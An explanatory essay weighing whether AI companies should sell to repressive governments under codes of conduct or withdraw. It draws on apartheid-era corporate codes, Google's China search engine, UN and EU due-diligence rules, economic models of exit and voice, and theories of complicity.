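# Should AI companies work in repressive markets under codes of conduct, or withdraw?

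## What AI companies sell to repressive states, and what staying or leaving involves

Some customers of artificial intelligence (AI) companies are governments that jail critics and censor what people read and write. A company can refuse to sell to such a government, or it can sell and try to limit how the government uses the product. Foreign manufacturers and banks faced the same choice in South Africa under apartheid, the system of white minority rule that ended in 1994, and internet firms faced it in China in the 2000s.

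Those who favour selling usually propose a code of conduct, a published set of rules that go beyond local law and that a company promises to follow, alone or with others. If the company also reserves the right to stop when the customer breaks its conditions, the arrangement is called conditional engagement. The alternative is withdrawal, which covers refusing to enter a market, blocking access from it, and closing or selling operations there. People who call for withdrawal object to what the company supplies. Many also object that the company gives the government legitimacy, meaning that its own people or foreigners accept it as rightful or respectable.

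The choice is harder because refusing a sale often does not keep the technology from the government. If an American company turns away an interior ministry, the ministry may find replacement supply, meaning whatever rivals provide after a company leaves or refuses a sale. It may also download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and nobody can withdraw because its developer has published its parameters.

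### Which countries count as repressive

A repressive market is a country whose government systematically punishes dissent, censors speech or denies political rights. There is no official list of these countries, but a common starting point is the annual survey by Freedom House, a pro-democracy research group in Washington. Its analysts give each country up to four points on each of 25 questions, ten about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties, for a maximum of 100. Freedom House uses the totals to rate each country Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

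Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the country 18 points, 5 for political rights and 13 for civil liberties, and rates it Not Free. It scores zero on nine questions, including those on electing the head of government, forming political parties, independent media, human rights organisations and an independent judiciary. Its highest scores are two points each, for safeguards against corruption and for religious freedom. The seven hereditary rulers hold all final authority.

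A company's sales department may look instead at the *2026 Index of Economic Freedom* from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. It rates the Emirates "mostly free", with 71.9 points and 23rd place in the world. The two scores are compatible, since a state can protect investors while it imprisons critics. That combination explains why the Emirates attract so much business that human rights groups dislike.

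The class of repressive states is harder to defend at its edges than at its centre. Freedom House rates Turkey, at 32 points, Not Free, like the Emirates, and Armenia, at 54, Partly Free, according to JAMnews' *Armenia and Georgia rated 'partly free' in updated Freedom House report* (2026). The United States is still rated Free, but L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026) puts it at 81, level with South Africa and its lowest score since the 100-point scale began in 2002. A rule of "no sales to Not Free countries" would treat Turkey and the Emirates alike and would not restrict sales to a police force in a country rated Free.

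Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, give a reason to worry about that last gap. They traced six AI systems from conception to current use: number-plate readers in the United States, face-recognition vans in Britain, SlimmeCheck in the Netherlands, Lavender in Israel, and one system each in China and Russia. They found features that help authoritarian practice, such as turning administrative records over to law enforcement or encoding the traits of protected groups, under both democratic and autocratic governments. Six cases, which the researchers picked partly because enough public documentation existed in English, cannot show how common such features are. But they are reason enough to treat a country's score as only a first screen, and to check who the buyer is and what the buyer wants the system for.

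### Five kinds of presence, and a sixth tie

The lightest form of presence is public access to a chatbot. The model stays on the company's computers, and the company can block an account or a whole country. The government is usually a regulator rather than a customer, but regulation still gives it plenty of power. In Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, Freedom House researchers note that China and Vietnam require both foreign and domestic chatbots to follow the Communist Party line on sensitive topics.

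AI companies sell programmatic access to firms. A firm's software sends text to the model through an interface and receives an answer, which the firm builds into its own product. The AI company knows which firm is paying, but it may not know that firm's customers, and one of them could be a government ministry. The company does have a usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with an AI system.

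A company that sells cloud services rents out storage, computing power and software tools. The customer decides what to run on them, including models from other developers, so the company supplies capacity for purposes it did not design.

Customising a model for a government involves the company much more closely, because its engineers adapt the system to that government's language, documents and rules. Such work can mix innocent and suspect aims, as in Thailand. In early 2025, a state science agency there released Pathumma, a language model trained to understand Thai context and culture. In June it announced money from a subsidiary of the chipmaker Nvidia to develop a Thai model further. Thai authorities also heavily censor criticism of the monarchy. The researchers writing in Just Security expect companies that yield to official pressure to build those restrictions into their models, though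 this is still a forecast.

Data centres are the biggest commitment, because they take years to build and cannot be moved if the company changes its mind. The Emirates announced a very large data centre project with the United States in May 2025, and Emirati officials presented it as essential to "data sovereignty". A data centre can also host a sovereign deployment, which is an AI system run on infrastructure that the customer's government controls, so that the supplier sees little of its use. Such projects are somewhat less independent than the word "sovereign" implies, since most depend on American or Chinese equipment, and Taiwanese companies make about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. That dependence gives suppliers leverage, meaning the ability to change the conduct of a customer, partner or government, though they presumably have more of it before delivery than after.

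Investment from a state fund is a separate tie from sales. The government buys a share of the company and need not receive any product, so no usage policy applies. A company could therefore refuse every sale to a country whose rulers own part of its stock. The concern is that the company may act, or stay silent, to keep an important shareholder content.

### What governments do with the technology

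Critics of these sales worry mainly that repressive states use AI for surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of dissidents. The evidence is much stronger for some of these uses than for others.

The standard example of surveillance is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the Chinese system among the six that Sania and colleagues studied. Police in the Xinjiang region use it to pool data about residents, most of them from Muslim minorities, and to flag people for investigation. The Russian system, Sfera, is a face-recognition network in the Moscow metro that police have used to detain people on their way to protests. According to the researchers, AI mainly lowers the cost of watching a population, which used to take a great deal of labour. Neither system needed a chatbot, but a language model that can read and sort intercepted messages would lower that cost further.

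Outsiders can easily test a chatbot for censorship. In November 2025 Gazzetta, a research lab that works on media resilience, questioned the Chinese model DeepSeek about labour organising in China, according to an article in Just Security. DeepSeek contained more information on the subject than Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT, but suppressed it more aggressively. So the developers had restricted the model's answers rather than keeping the information out of it.

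The use of particular AI systems for propaganda is less well documented. *United Arab Emirates*, from Freedom House's separate survey of internet freedom, describes officials and government supporters using sophisticated technology to spread disinformation. It also reports that Dubai's tourism authority began a programme in April 2025 to pay influencers for pro-government messages. The programme pays people rather than using AI, so it shows only that there is demand for such messages, which a text or video generator could meet cheaply. The report also records long prison sentences for human rights defenders over what they had put online, and gives the country 5 points out of 40 for its treatment of users' rights.

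Responsibility for such systems tends to be shared among several parties. Sania and colleagues conclude that developers, administrators and ordinary users each make choices that turn a system to authoritarian ends, and that fragmented systems escape oversight because no single party is accountable for them. A foreign AI company will often supply one of several components. This does not excuse the company, but it makes how much it contributed a legitimate question.

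### Degrees of leaving

A company can withdraw partly or completely. It can turn down the interior ministry and still serve hospitals, or sell to the ministry but exclude face recognition. It can sign no new contracts and let existing ones expire, or suspend service until the customer makes a required change. Blocking a country's users from a chatbot goes further and takes little engineering, although people with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks will get around it. In a complete withdrawal, the company closes or sells everything it has in the country. Selling is a more ambiguous form of withdrawal than closing, since the servers and staff may carry on as before under an owner with fewer scruples.

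The Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, trade unions and charities, uses the term "responsible disengagement" for a partial or full withdrawal in which the company identifies and reduces the harm its departure does to people. The definition comes from supply chains, where the people at risk are mostly workers. For an AI company, the people at risk would include users who lose a service and anyone whose data remains on a server that someone else now owns.

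Divestment is different from withdrawal, although campaigners often demand both. Investors who divest sell their shares in companies that operate in a country. Other investors then own the shares, and the companies may stay in the country. Divestment can affect the government only indirectly, by lowering a company's share price, damaging its reputation or worrying its managers.

### What the United Nations asks of companies

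Both camps appeal to the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles set a standard of conduct for every company wherever it operates, whether or not the local government meets its own obligations, but they create no new international law. Under them, a company cannot offset a failure in one place with good works in another.

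Under Principle 13, a company can be involved in harm by causing it, by contributing to it, or by being directly linked to it through a business relationship without contributing. For example, a company that deletes peaceful political speech from its own service would cause the harm. One that adapts a model to sort police intercepts by the speaker's opinions would contribute to what the police then do. A cloud provider may be only linked if a ministry keeps the database of those intercepts on its ordinary storage. The Principles contain no test for general-purpose technology, and much of the argument about AI sales is over where contribution ends and linkage begins. The distinction matters because a company that caused or contributed to harm should help to put it right, while one that is only linked need not.

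A company should carry out human rights due diligence, the process of identifying, preventing and reporting harm to people that is linked to its business. Under the UN text, companies should begin as early as possible because the terms of a contract can raise or lower the risk, which for a data centre means starting before anyone signs.

Principle 19 deals with what to do next:

1. A company that causes harm should stop.
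2. A company that contributes should stop contributing, and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains.
3. A company that is only linked should weigh its leverage over the other party, how crucial the relationship is, how severe the abuse is, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people. If it has leverage, it should use it.
4. If it has none, it should look for ways to gain some, for instance by offering incentives or by acting together with others.
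5. If that fails too, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account credible assessments of the harm that leaving would do.

The last step is only to consider leaving, so the sequence never requires a linked company to leave, and it sets no deadline for the company's efforts to reduce the abuse. It makes some allowance for a "crucial" relationship, meaning one that provides something essential with no reasonable alternative source. A manufacturer's relationship with its only supplier of a part fits that definition. A government that only buys AI provides revenue, which hardly qualifies, but one that provides the land and electricity for a data centre might. Even in a crucial relationship, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change. While it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the abuse, and should accept the reputational, financial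 or legal consequences.

In a state that censors, obeying local law can conflict with respecting human rights. Under Principle 23, companies should do both, and where the two conflict, they should honour human rights as far as circumstances allow. A chatbot operator in Vietnam could read that as permission to censor only as much as the government forces it to. The principle is stricter about gross abuses: companies should treat the risk of involvement in them as a matter of legal compliance.

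The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, reads the Principles as calling for case-by-case judgement. In *Businesses must respond to human rights abuses in Gaza and beyond*, it accepts that a company contributing directly to serious abuse may need to withdraw quickly, but argues that when the link is indirect, sustained engagement can sometimes do more good than an abrupt exit.

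The UN human rights office (OHCHR) addresses this question in *Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts* (2023). According to Ethical Trade Denmark's *Human Rights Due Diligence in Challenging Contexts* (2024), the term "challenging contexts" covers disasters, conflict and systematic violations imposed by a state, so it includes repressive markets. The office's main point is that risks to a company differ from risks to people. A company under public pressure may improve its reputation by leaving without helping the people it leaves behind, and the office expects it to give those people weight in its decision.

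Under the same guidance, paying taxes to an abusive government is not enough by itself to make a company "involved" in the abuse. B4Ukraine's *The Business of Leaving* cites this passage, although the coalition presses companies to quit Russia and maintains that they can and should. On this reading, an AI company does not become party to repression simply by paying taxes on an office in a repressive country, and a charge of involvement has to be based on what it sells or does there.

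### What European law adds

The Principles are not legally binding. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) was meant to turn part of them into law by requiring large companies to carry out due diligence on human rights and the environment. Lawmakers postponed it in April 2025 and cut it back in February 2026. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million in the original. Companies from outside the EU are covered if their turnover within it is more than €1.5 billion, a threshold the big American cloud providers easily exceed. As of December 2026, no company has to comply with the directive yet. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the rules into national law and will apply most of them from 26 July 2029, according to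 EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026).

The European Union's 2026 revision also softened the rule on leaving. The 2024 text required companies to end a relationship in severe cases when all else had failed. Under the revised rules, the last resort is to suspend it. The company must sign nothing new with the partner, suspend the activities concerned if the governing law allows it, and use the suspension as leverage. It need not suspend if doing so would foreseeably cause manifestly worse harm. It cannot be penalized for staying as long as it can reasonably expect its plan for improvement to succeed. Where penalties apply, national authorities can set them no higher than 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

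The larger gap for AI sales is that the directive's downstream duties cover only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, not a police force that uses a model. The directive also excludes the distribution of export-controlled goods once a government has authorised the export. BSR, a consultancy on responsible business, points out in *EU CSDDD Finalized* (2026) that companies must still address harm from their own products, such as a discriminatory AI system, but finds it unclear how far this duty reaches when a customer misuses one. That uncertainty would be a greater risk for a company that customised a model for a ministry than for one that rented the ministry a server. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD downstream impacts of technology*, campaigners argued for a duty that would follow products, including generative AI tools and data centres,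 to their users.

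## The case for staying under a code of conduct

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, wrote the best-known corporate code of the apartheid years, but he first called for companies to withdraw from South Africa. He joined the board of General Motors in 1971, and at his first shareholder meeting he spoke for an Episcopal Church resolution asking the company to leave the country. *Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman, 2003) reports that the resolution won 1.29 percent of the shares voted. By 1975 Sullivan had persuaded no company to leave, according to The Harvard Crimson, and he changed tactics.

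Sullivan explains the change in a mid-1980s Christianity Today interview, *What Is the Solution to South Africa's Racial Problems?* When he passed through Johannesburg, labour leaders and others urged him to use corporations against apartheid. Police then strip-searched him at the airport. He resolved to use American companies "as a lever for change", and in March 1977 he published six principles, which twelve companies signed at first. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* (1986), signatories promised to desegregate their workplaces, treat employees fairly, pay equally for equal work, train and promote black staff, and improve their lives outside work.

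Sullivan did not think a company did good merely by being there. "It was not important to me whether the companies stayed or not," he told the interviewer, but those that stayed had to confront the system. He also said he would call for every American company to leave if the government had not ended statutory apartheid by the spring of 1987.

Sal Marzullo, an executive at the oil company Mobil who chaired the unit through which the signatories ran the programme, made a broader claim. "Corporate presence is better than corporate absence," he wrote in 1987, in a passage that Seidman quotes. He argued that the signatories had begun to persuade white South Africans that the country needed reform to survive. Taken literally, Marzullo's sentence would justify staying whatever the company did. Sullivan's position is easier to defend because it makes the right to stay depend on conduct.

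### Leverage from inside

An AI company that stays can bargain by offering or withholding new models, repairs, security updates and engineers' time, and a government that wants these things has a reason to listen. If the company withdraws, it loses that leverage.

Chester Crocker applied similar reasoning to relations between states. In a 1980 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he criticised President Carter's public pressure on South Africa. According to *Constructive Engagement and the Sullivan Principles*, Crocker thought that harsh words and an embargo had only made the South African government mistrustful. He wanted the United States to drop punitive trade measures and open a dialogue, so that it could use a friendlier relationship to guide the country away from apartheid. He became President Reagan's assistant secretary of state for African affairs in 1981, and his doctrine of "constructive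 engagement" became American policy. The administration also encouraged American firms to employ people fairly, which made corporate codes part of its diplomacy.

Congress ended the policy in October 1986, when it imposed sanctions over Reagan's veto. According to most later assessments, the policy failed to bring about reform inside South Africa, where repression worsened in the early 1980s. Crocker credits it with helping produce the 1988 settlement over Namibia and Angola.

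Crocker's policy of constructive engagement was to remove penalties first and hope for influence later, so it differed from conditional engagement despite the similar names. When a company states no conditions, outsiders can hardly tell whether it is quietly using its influence or just doing business.

Sullivan's mechanism also applies only partly to AI. He expected companies to change their workplaces, and the workers to do the rest: "Once the black worker is empowered, he will speak out for himself." A manufacturer could desegregate its canteen, but an AI company that sells to an interior ministry wants to change what happens in offices it does not run. The company controls its product, so it can refuse to build a feature, or it can keep the model on its own servers, where it can cut off a customer. It therefore has the most leverage over a service it hosts and the least over a sovereign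 deployment.

### What users gain

A company may do some good for people living under a repressive government even if it cannot change that government at all. Google made this argument to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2006, weeks after it launched Google.cn, a censored search engine for China (Schrage 2006, *Testimony of Google Inc*). According to the testimony, Chinese filtering made the uncensored Google.com unreachable about 10 percent of the time, and its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Baidu's share of the market had risen from 2.5 to 46 percent in two years, while Google's had fallen below 30 percent. Servers inside China would solve the problem, but Google needed a licence to run them, and licensed companies had to censor.

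Google estimated that censorship would affect fewer than 2 percent of searches. It promised to tell users whenever it had removed results, to keep Google.com available, and not to host email or blogs in China, because a government may claim data stored on its territory. Schrage also said it would be "disingenuous" to claim that the company did not care about so large a market.

The 2 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it counts a search for the weather the same as a search for a banned newspaper, and the censors care only about the newspaper. A better measure would be how much political information people could find through Google.cn but not through Baidu. By that measure the notices were a real gain, since a user who saw one at least learned that something was missing.

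OpenAI also promises access. Under the agreement in its *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the United Arab Emirates would become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, and OpenAI's tools would support healthcare, education and "government". Support for government means the agreement would strengthen the state along with its citizens, unlike a better search engine, which mostly helps the person searching.

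### The rival who would take the contract

Defenders of a sale often say that somebody worse would make it instead. Schrage warned that if Google stayed away, it would leave the market to local portals that might care less about access to information. OpenAI applies the same argument to political systems. In a 2025 security document quoted in Sherwood News' *OpenAI's plan for "democratic AI"* (2025), it proposes to support countries "that would prefer to build on democratic AI rails". It says the alternative is authoritarian AI, whose makers would use it to consolidate power. The "rails" are infrastructure such as data centres, which OpenAI would help to build in coordination with the American government. A country that builds on this infrastructure will probably depend on American suppliers for years. If those suppliers turn a country away, it may come to depend on Chinese ones.

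Sherwood News points out that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia are monarchies with a history of human rights violations. The word "democratic" describes where the technology comes from, not how the customer uses it. OpenAI's announcement of the Emirati project gives a planned capacity of one gigawatt and mentions Emirati investment in the United States, but contains no conditions on surveillance or censorship.

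A company's presence in a repressive market benefits people there only if it behaves better than its replacement would. If it supplies the same surveillance system on the same terms, the people under surveillance gain nothing from its staying. Seidman reports an example from South Africa in which the replacement was worse, told by Reid Weedon, who ran the grading of companies under Sullivan's code. A local manager had raised his firm from the bottom grade to the top. The next day, its American parent announced that it had sold the firm to a South African conglomerate. The new owners told the manager to stop running it "as a charitable institution" and to drop what he had been doing under the code. Weedon opposed withdrawal and chose the example, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

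### Why companies would want a shared code

A government that negotiates with suppliers one at a time can tell each of them that a competitor has already agreed. This tactic stops working if the suppliers have all promised to refuse the same things. Carnegie Council's *The Promise of Corporate Codes of Conduct* (2000) argues in game-theory terms that common rules can make cooperation more rewarding and limit the damage from other players' opportunism.

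Foreign internet companies in China gave officials a chance to hold up one company as an example to the others. Yahoo signed an industry pledge that included restrictions on content. Google and Microsoft did not sign it, according to Human Rights Watch. Human rights groups objected that Chinese law did not require Yahoo to sign, and Yahoo replied that the pledge added nothing to its existing legal duties.

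Sullivan came closer to getting companies to act together. According to Multinational Monitor, all but two of the 50 largest American industrial companies that did business in South Africa signed his principles. But his code covered only American firms, and an AI code that left out Chinese suppliers would have the same gap. It would work best for products that a government cannot easily get elsewhere. That describes the most advanced chips much better than chatbots, since a ministry can download an open-weight model.

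### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for this debate in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Exit takes less effort, but the managers may never learn why people left. Hirschman also thought the possibility of exit could strengthen voice, since managers have more reason to listen to people who might leave.

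Sullivan's experience supports this. He told pension funds, state legislators and schools to sell their holdings in companies that did not support his principles, and he called the divestment movement "one of my greatest helps".

Exit and voice can refer to investors selling or voting their shares in a company, or to a company leaving a country or pressing its government for change. The leading formal model shows why it is risky to apply a result about investors to companies' dealings with governments.

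### A model of shareholders who care a little

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare voting with divestment and consumer boycotts. Their example is pollution, and their main assumptions about voting are these:

- A company can stay dirty and cause harm worth *h*, or pay a fixed cost *d* to become clean. Everyone knows both amounts.
- The harm is so widely spread that no investor notices their own part of it.
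- Each of *r* investors owns an equal small share of every company. They hold a binding vote on whether a company becomes clean, and each votes as if their own vote will decide the matter.
- Investors give a weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, to other people's gains and losses. Someone with a *λ* of 0.01 would give up one cent to bring others a dollar.

Consider one investor deciding how to vote. If the company becomes clean, this investor loses *d/r*. Everyone else gains *h*, less the part of the cost that falls on the other shareholders, which is (1 − 1/*r*)*d*. The investor multiplies that net gain by *λ* and votes for the clean option if

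−*d/r* + *λ*[*h* − (1 − 1/*r*)*d*] > 0.

As the number of investors grows, the personal loss *d/r* shrinks towards zero, while the gain to others approaches *h* − *d*. For any *λ* above zero, the test becomes whether *h* exceeds *d*. A majority of investors who care only slightly about other people will therefore vote for what a benevolent planner would choose.

Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could either burn a toxic waste product or release it into the Ohio River. DuPont released it, causing $350 million of harm, when burning it would have cost $19 million. An owner with 20 percent of the shares, the stake one family then held, would have lost $3.8 million if the company had burned the waste. Other people would have gained about $335 million, so this owner would have needed a *λ* of just over 0.01 to vote for burning. (The economists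 have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.) Someone with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have lost only 19 cents, while others gained $331 million. With a *λ* of one billionth, that gain would count for 33 cents, enough for this person to vote for burning too.

Divestment requires far more of investors than voting does. When some investors refuse to hold dirty companies, others buy the shares at a slight discount. If a tenth of investors divest, share values fall by only a tenth of the cost of cleaning up, which gives few managers a reason to switch. Divestors also earn less because they own the clean companies, which are less profitable. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody would divest unless some investors had a *λ* of at least 0.04, and some companies would stay dirty as long as any investors were below that level. The vote works better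 because, like a tax, it makes every shareholder pay once the majority has decided.

Whether shareholders can restrain a company by voting depends on who they are. If most of them are entirely selfish, voting achieves nothing and divestment may achieve a little. Shareholders cannot win a vote against one person who controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. A large shareholder also bears more of the cost of restraint, and a state fund whose government is the company's customer has a further reason to vote against it.

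Broccardo and colleagues admit that they treat people's preferences as fixed, which is a larger limitation. A divestment campaign makes news each time a famous institution joins, and it can change what people care about. They concede that exit may work better than voice for a committed minority.

### Where the model does not fit a government

In this model, "clean" means whatever shareholders vote for, which may include leaving the country. In the 1971 resolution at General Motors, for example, shareholders used their voice to demand withdrawal. The model therefore supports voting over selling shares, but it doesn't settle whether the company should stay in the country.

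A company also has no vote in a foreign government. It can argue, bargain or threaten to leave, but the rulers decide, and they may value the surveillance more than anything the company can offer. DuPont could have stopped its pollution by burning the waste, whereas an AI supplier can add safeguards that the government may be able to remove in a sovereign deployment, and the supplier may not find out. The amounts *h* and *d* are then no longer known to everyone. The government can also raise *d* at any time by threatening to expel a company that enforces its terms.

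The model also leaves out replacement supply, because no new polluter appears when an old one cleans up. Suppose an AI sale had DuPont's numbers, so that it would do $350 million of harm and refusing it would cost the company $19 million in profit. If rivals would do 95 percent of the same harm anyway, refusing would prevent only $17.5 million of harm, less than the $19 million in lost profit, and the same voters would now approve the sale. This puts numbers on the rival argument, but the result depends on the 95 percent estimate, which a company trying to win a contract has every reason to inflate.

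### What the case for staying requires

The conditions have to be specific enough for an outsider to tell when the customer has broken them. Sullivan's demand was specific because it named the laws that had to be repealed and set a deadline. Google, by contrast, told Congress that it would "not hesitate to reconsider" if it could not achieve its objectives in China, which left Google to judge whether it had achieved them. A usable condition for an AI contract might forbid a police force from ranking people by their political opinions, and set a date for ending service if it did.

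Someone other than the company and the customer also has to check compliance with the code. The Carnegie Council essay defends voluntary codes, yet it calls a code worthless by itself and cites a study of 132 codes that treated monitoring and sanctions as the main test of seriousness. An auditor of an AI system would need its usage logs. If those logs are on government servers, the company has to secure access before it delivers anything.

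The company must also be willing to lose money. The Carnegie Council essay argues that companies carry out a code best when they regard it as their own. But Seidman found that companies showed no interest in Sullivan's code until activists in the United States and South Africa pressured them. Her evidence should count for more here, because it comes from a repressive market and concerns a code that could cost its signatories business. When Sullivan's deadline for ending apartheid passed in 1987, he called on the signatories to leave South Africa and withdrew his support for the programme.

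## The case for withdrawing

When Sullivan told companies in 1987 to leave South Africa, he adopted a position the anti-apartheid movement had held for years. Activists argued that a company supported the government simply by operating there, however well it treated its workers. The companies paid taxes to a repressive state and supplied goods and services to its army. Seidman reports that many American church groups had reached the same conclusion as the activists by the late 1960s.

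Polaroid was an early target. In October 1970, a black couple who worked for the company in the United States discovered that the South African authorities used its film in the passes that controlled where black people could go. They publicised the sales, especially among their co-workers, and forced Polaroid to stop selling in South Africa. Their complaint was about how the film was used, so better treatment of Polaroid's own staff would not have answered it.

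Schmidt (1982), in *One Step—in the Wrong Direction*, argued that American companies' technology helped the South African government maintain a sophisticated security apparatus, and that this mattered far more than desegregating canteens under Sullivan's code. By October 1981, 144 of about 350 American companies had signed the code. They employed only 0.7 percent of the country's black workers, counting everyone the government classed as African, "coloured" or Asian. Yet American companies held 33 percent of the market for motor vehicles, 44 percent for petroleum products and 70 percent for computers.

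South African law could also force a subsidiary to serve the state. Under the National Key Points Act of 1980, companies that the government designated as "key" had to cooperate with the army during unrest, and they could not tell their foreign parents about the designation. Headquarters in Detroit could therefore sign a code of conduct without knowing what its South African factory had agreed to do.

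Desmond Tutu, then general secretary of the South African Council of Churches, told an American audience in 1981 that the companies' claim to be a force for progress was "humbug". He rejected the code because it did not aim to change the structure of apartheid, which he wanted dismantled, not "made more comfortable". FOSATU, a federation of black trade unions, had already called the principles "camouflage for employers". A spokesman for its motor workers' union told Schmidt that desegregated eating facilities were unimportant to his members, and that nobody had asked them what they wanted. In 1980, Ford and Kellogg were the only American companies that had signed contracts with African unions.

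Sullivan later strengthened the code, and in December 1984 the signatories agreed to lobby the government against apartheid. Black trade unionists still regarded it as corporate camouflage, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Slippery Sullivan Principles* (1985). Even the stronger version let companies pay taxes to the government and sell strategic goods to its military.

Schmidt was a committed opponent of the code and chose whom to quote. Because South African law treated calls for sanctions or withdrawal as treason, it was hard to find out how many people agreed with Tutu. Activists also had tactical reasons for refusing to compare one company's wages with another's. Seidman writes that they could not get the information and thought such comparisons would weaken public outrage.

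The movement's argument about sales applies to AI better than its argument about taxes. The UN human rights office does not think that paying taxes is enough to involve a company in abuse. Selling a ministry the software it uses to watch its critics connects the company to abuse much more closely. But an AI company's usage policy covers what the customer does with the product, which Sullivan's code did not. Tutu's objection therefore applies fully to a company that answers complaints about police surveillance by pointing to its local training programmes, but less to one that forbids the surveillance and can enforce the ban.

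### Keeping power from autocrats

Some people want to withhold AI from repressive governments because of the power it could give them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage quoted in The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, he wrote that democracies "need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world. Otherwise, he argued, authoritarian states might overpower the democracies and would be free to use AI against their own people.

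Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. As its adversaries became more isolated, they would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by competing.

Amodei returned to the subject in 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that AI would change autocracy itself. A dictator needs soldiers, police and informers, and some of them will refuse the worst orders. AI could do their work without refusing. It could also read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. If he is right, a sale that helps an autocrat build such a system could do irreversible harm.

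Amodei's main recommendation is to sell no chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing advanced chips, and he expects powerful AI to arrive before China catches up. He rejects the argument that sales would keep China dependent on American chips, saying that China will build its own industry anyway and that sales only help it in the meantime.

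This reasoning does not justify withdrawing from every repressive market. Amodei considers other undemocratic countries a smaller danger, since most of them have no company that can build a leading model. Their governments could still seize a large data centre and use the AI running on it, so he advises caution about building very large ones where the rule of law is weak. But he also sees a case for building there, because it might help democracies compete with China. His strategy could therefore allow a partnership with a Gulf monarchy that imprisons its critics.

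The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars*, objects that the strategy would start a race. If the United States and its allies hurry to build AI that matches people at nearly every mental task, China will hurry too, and both will neglect safety. Tegmark expects the race to produce machines that neither side can control. But his objection is mainly to developing AI quickly, and a company could refuse to sell to China without speeding up its own work. Amodei now argues that denying China chips would give democracies a few years to proceed more carefully. That helps only if they use the time for safety, and competition among their own companies makes this less likely.

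Anthropic applied part of this thinking in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), when it barred sales to any organisation more than 50 percent owned by companies based in places it does not serve, such as China, even if the organisation operates elsewhere. It reasoned that governments there can compel companies to share data or work with intelligence services. The South African government had used the Key Points Act to compel subsidiaries in much the same way.

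### Refusing to take part

After President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, the Gulf Centre for Human Rights criticised AI deals in the region that lacked commitments to protect human rights (*In the "AI race" human rights should not be left behind*, 2025). It warned, for example, that without due diligence and clear safeguards, investment in Humain, a Saudi company developing a large language model, would further restrict what people can say online. It also pointed out that governments in the region have repeatedly used surveillance technology against activists, journalists and academics.

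The centre asked for safeguards and export controls, but not for every company to leave. Langlois, a foreign policy analyst, also criticises the deals but would permit some of them. In *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE*, he expects Gulf investors to use AI to control their populations, but he regards urban planning and healthcare as low-risk uses. These criticisms justify complete withdrawal only when combined with something like Tutu's claim that ordinary business also sustains the system.

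A company that wants to limit a government's power and one that wants no part in abuse will sometimes refuse different sales. Suppose a small dictatorship wants to buy a model to write smears against a journalist. The sale would hardly affect the balance of power between states, but the company would be taking part in an abuse. If a Chinese university wants thousands of advanced chips for weather research, the research need not harm anyone, but someone who shares Amodei's worries would refuse the sale because the chips would add to China's AI capacity.

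The same distinction applies to The Intercept's charge that Anthropic is hypocritical to warn about authoritarian AI while MGX, an investment company controlled by Abu Dhabi's royal family, owns part of it. Someone concerned only with military and technical power could accept the investment, because it need not give Abu Dhabi any AI. It is harder to defend for someone who thinks a company should not enrich repressive rulers, and Amodei acknowledged in a 2025 memo that the investment would enrich them.

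### What makes a supplier complicit

A supplier can be partly to blame for an abuse that it did not commit or want. In Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), someone is complicit in another's wrongdoing if three conditions hold:

- They contribute to it, and the contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental.
- They know that they are contributing, or are at fault for not knowing.
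- They know that what the other party is doing is wrong.

An accomplice need not share the wrongdoer's purpose, so an AI company that wants only to be paid can still be complicit in what the police do with its model. In a sovereign deployment, a company that agreed to see nothing of its customer's work, despite good reason to expect abuse, could hardly claim ignorance afterwards.

Complicity comes in degrees. A summary of the theory, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives this formula:

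blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how freely the supplier acted and how much it knew. Badness measures how serious the main wrong was, and contribution reaches 1 when the supplier's part in that wrong was essential.

Suppose a police force jails people for their opinions, a wrong with a badness of 10. A company freely and knowingly sells it a model that does a fifth of the work of finding them, but does not want anyone jailed. Responsibility is 1, contribution is 0.2 and shared purpose is 0, so the blame comes to 2. If the police could not have found these people without the model, contribution rises to 1 and blame to 10. If the company neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the police were doing, responsibility and blame are both 0. Nobody can measure badness on a scale of ten, so the formula is useful only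 for comparing cases.

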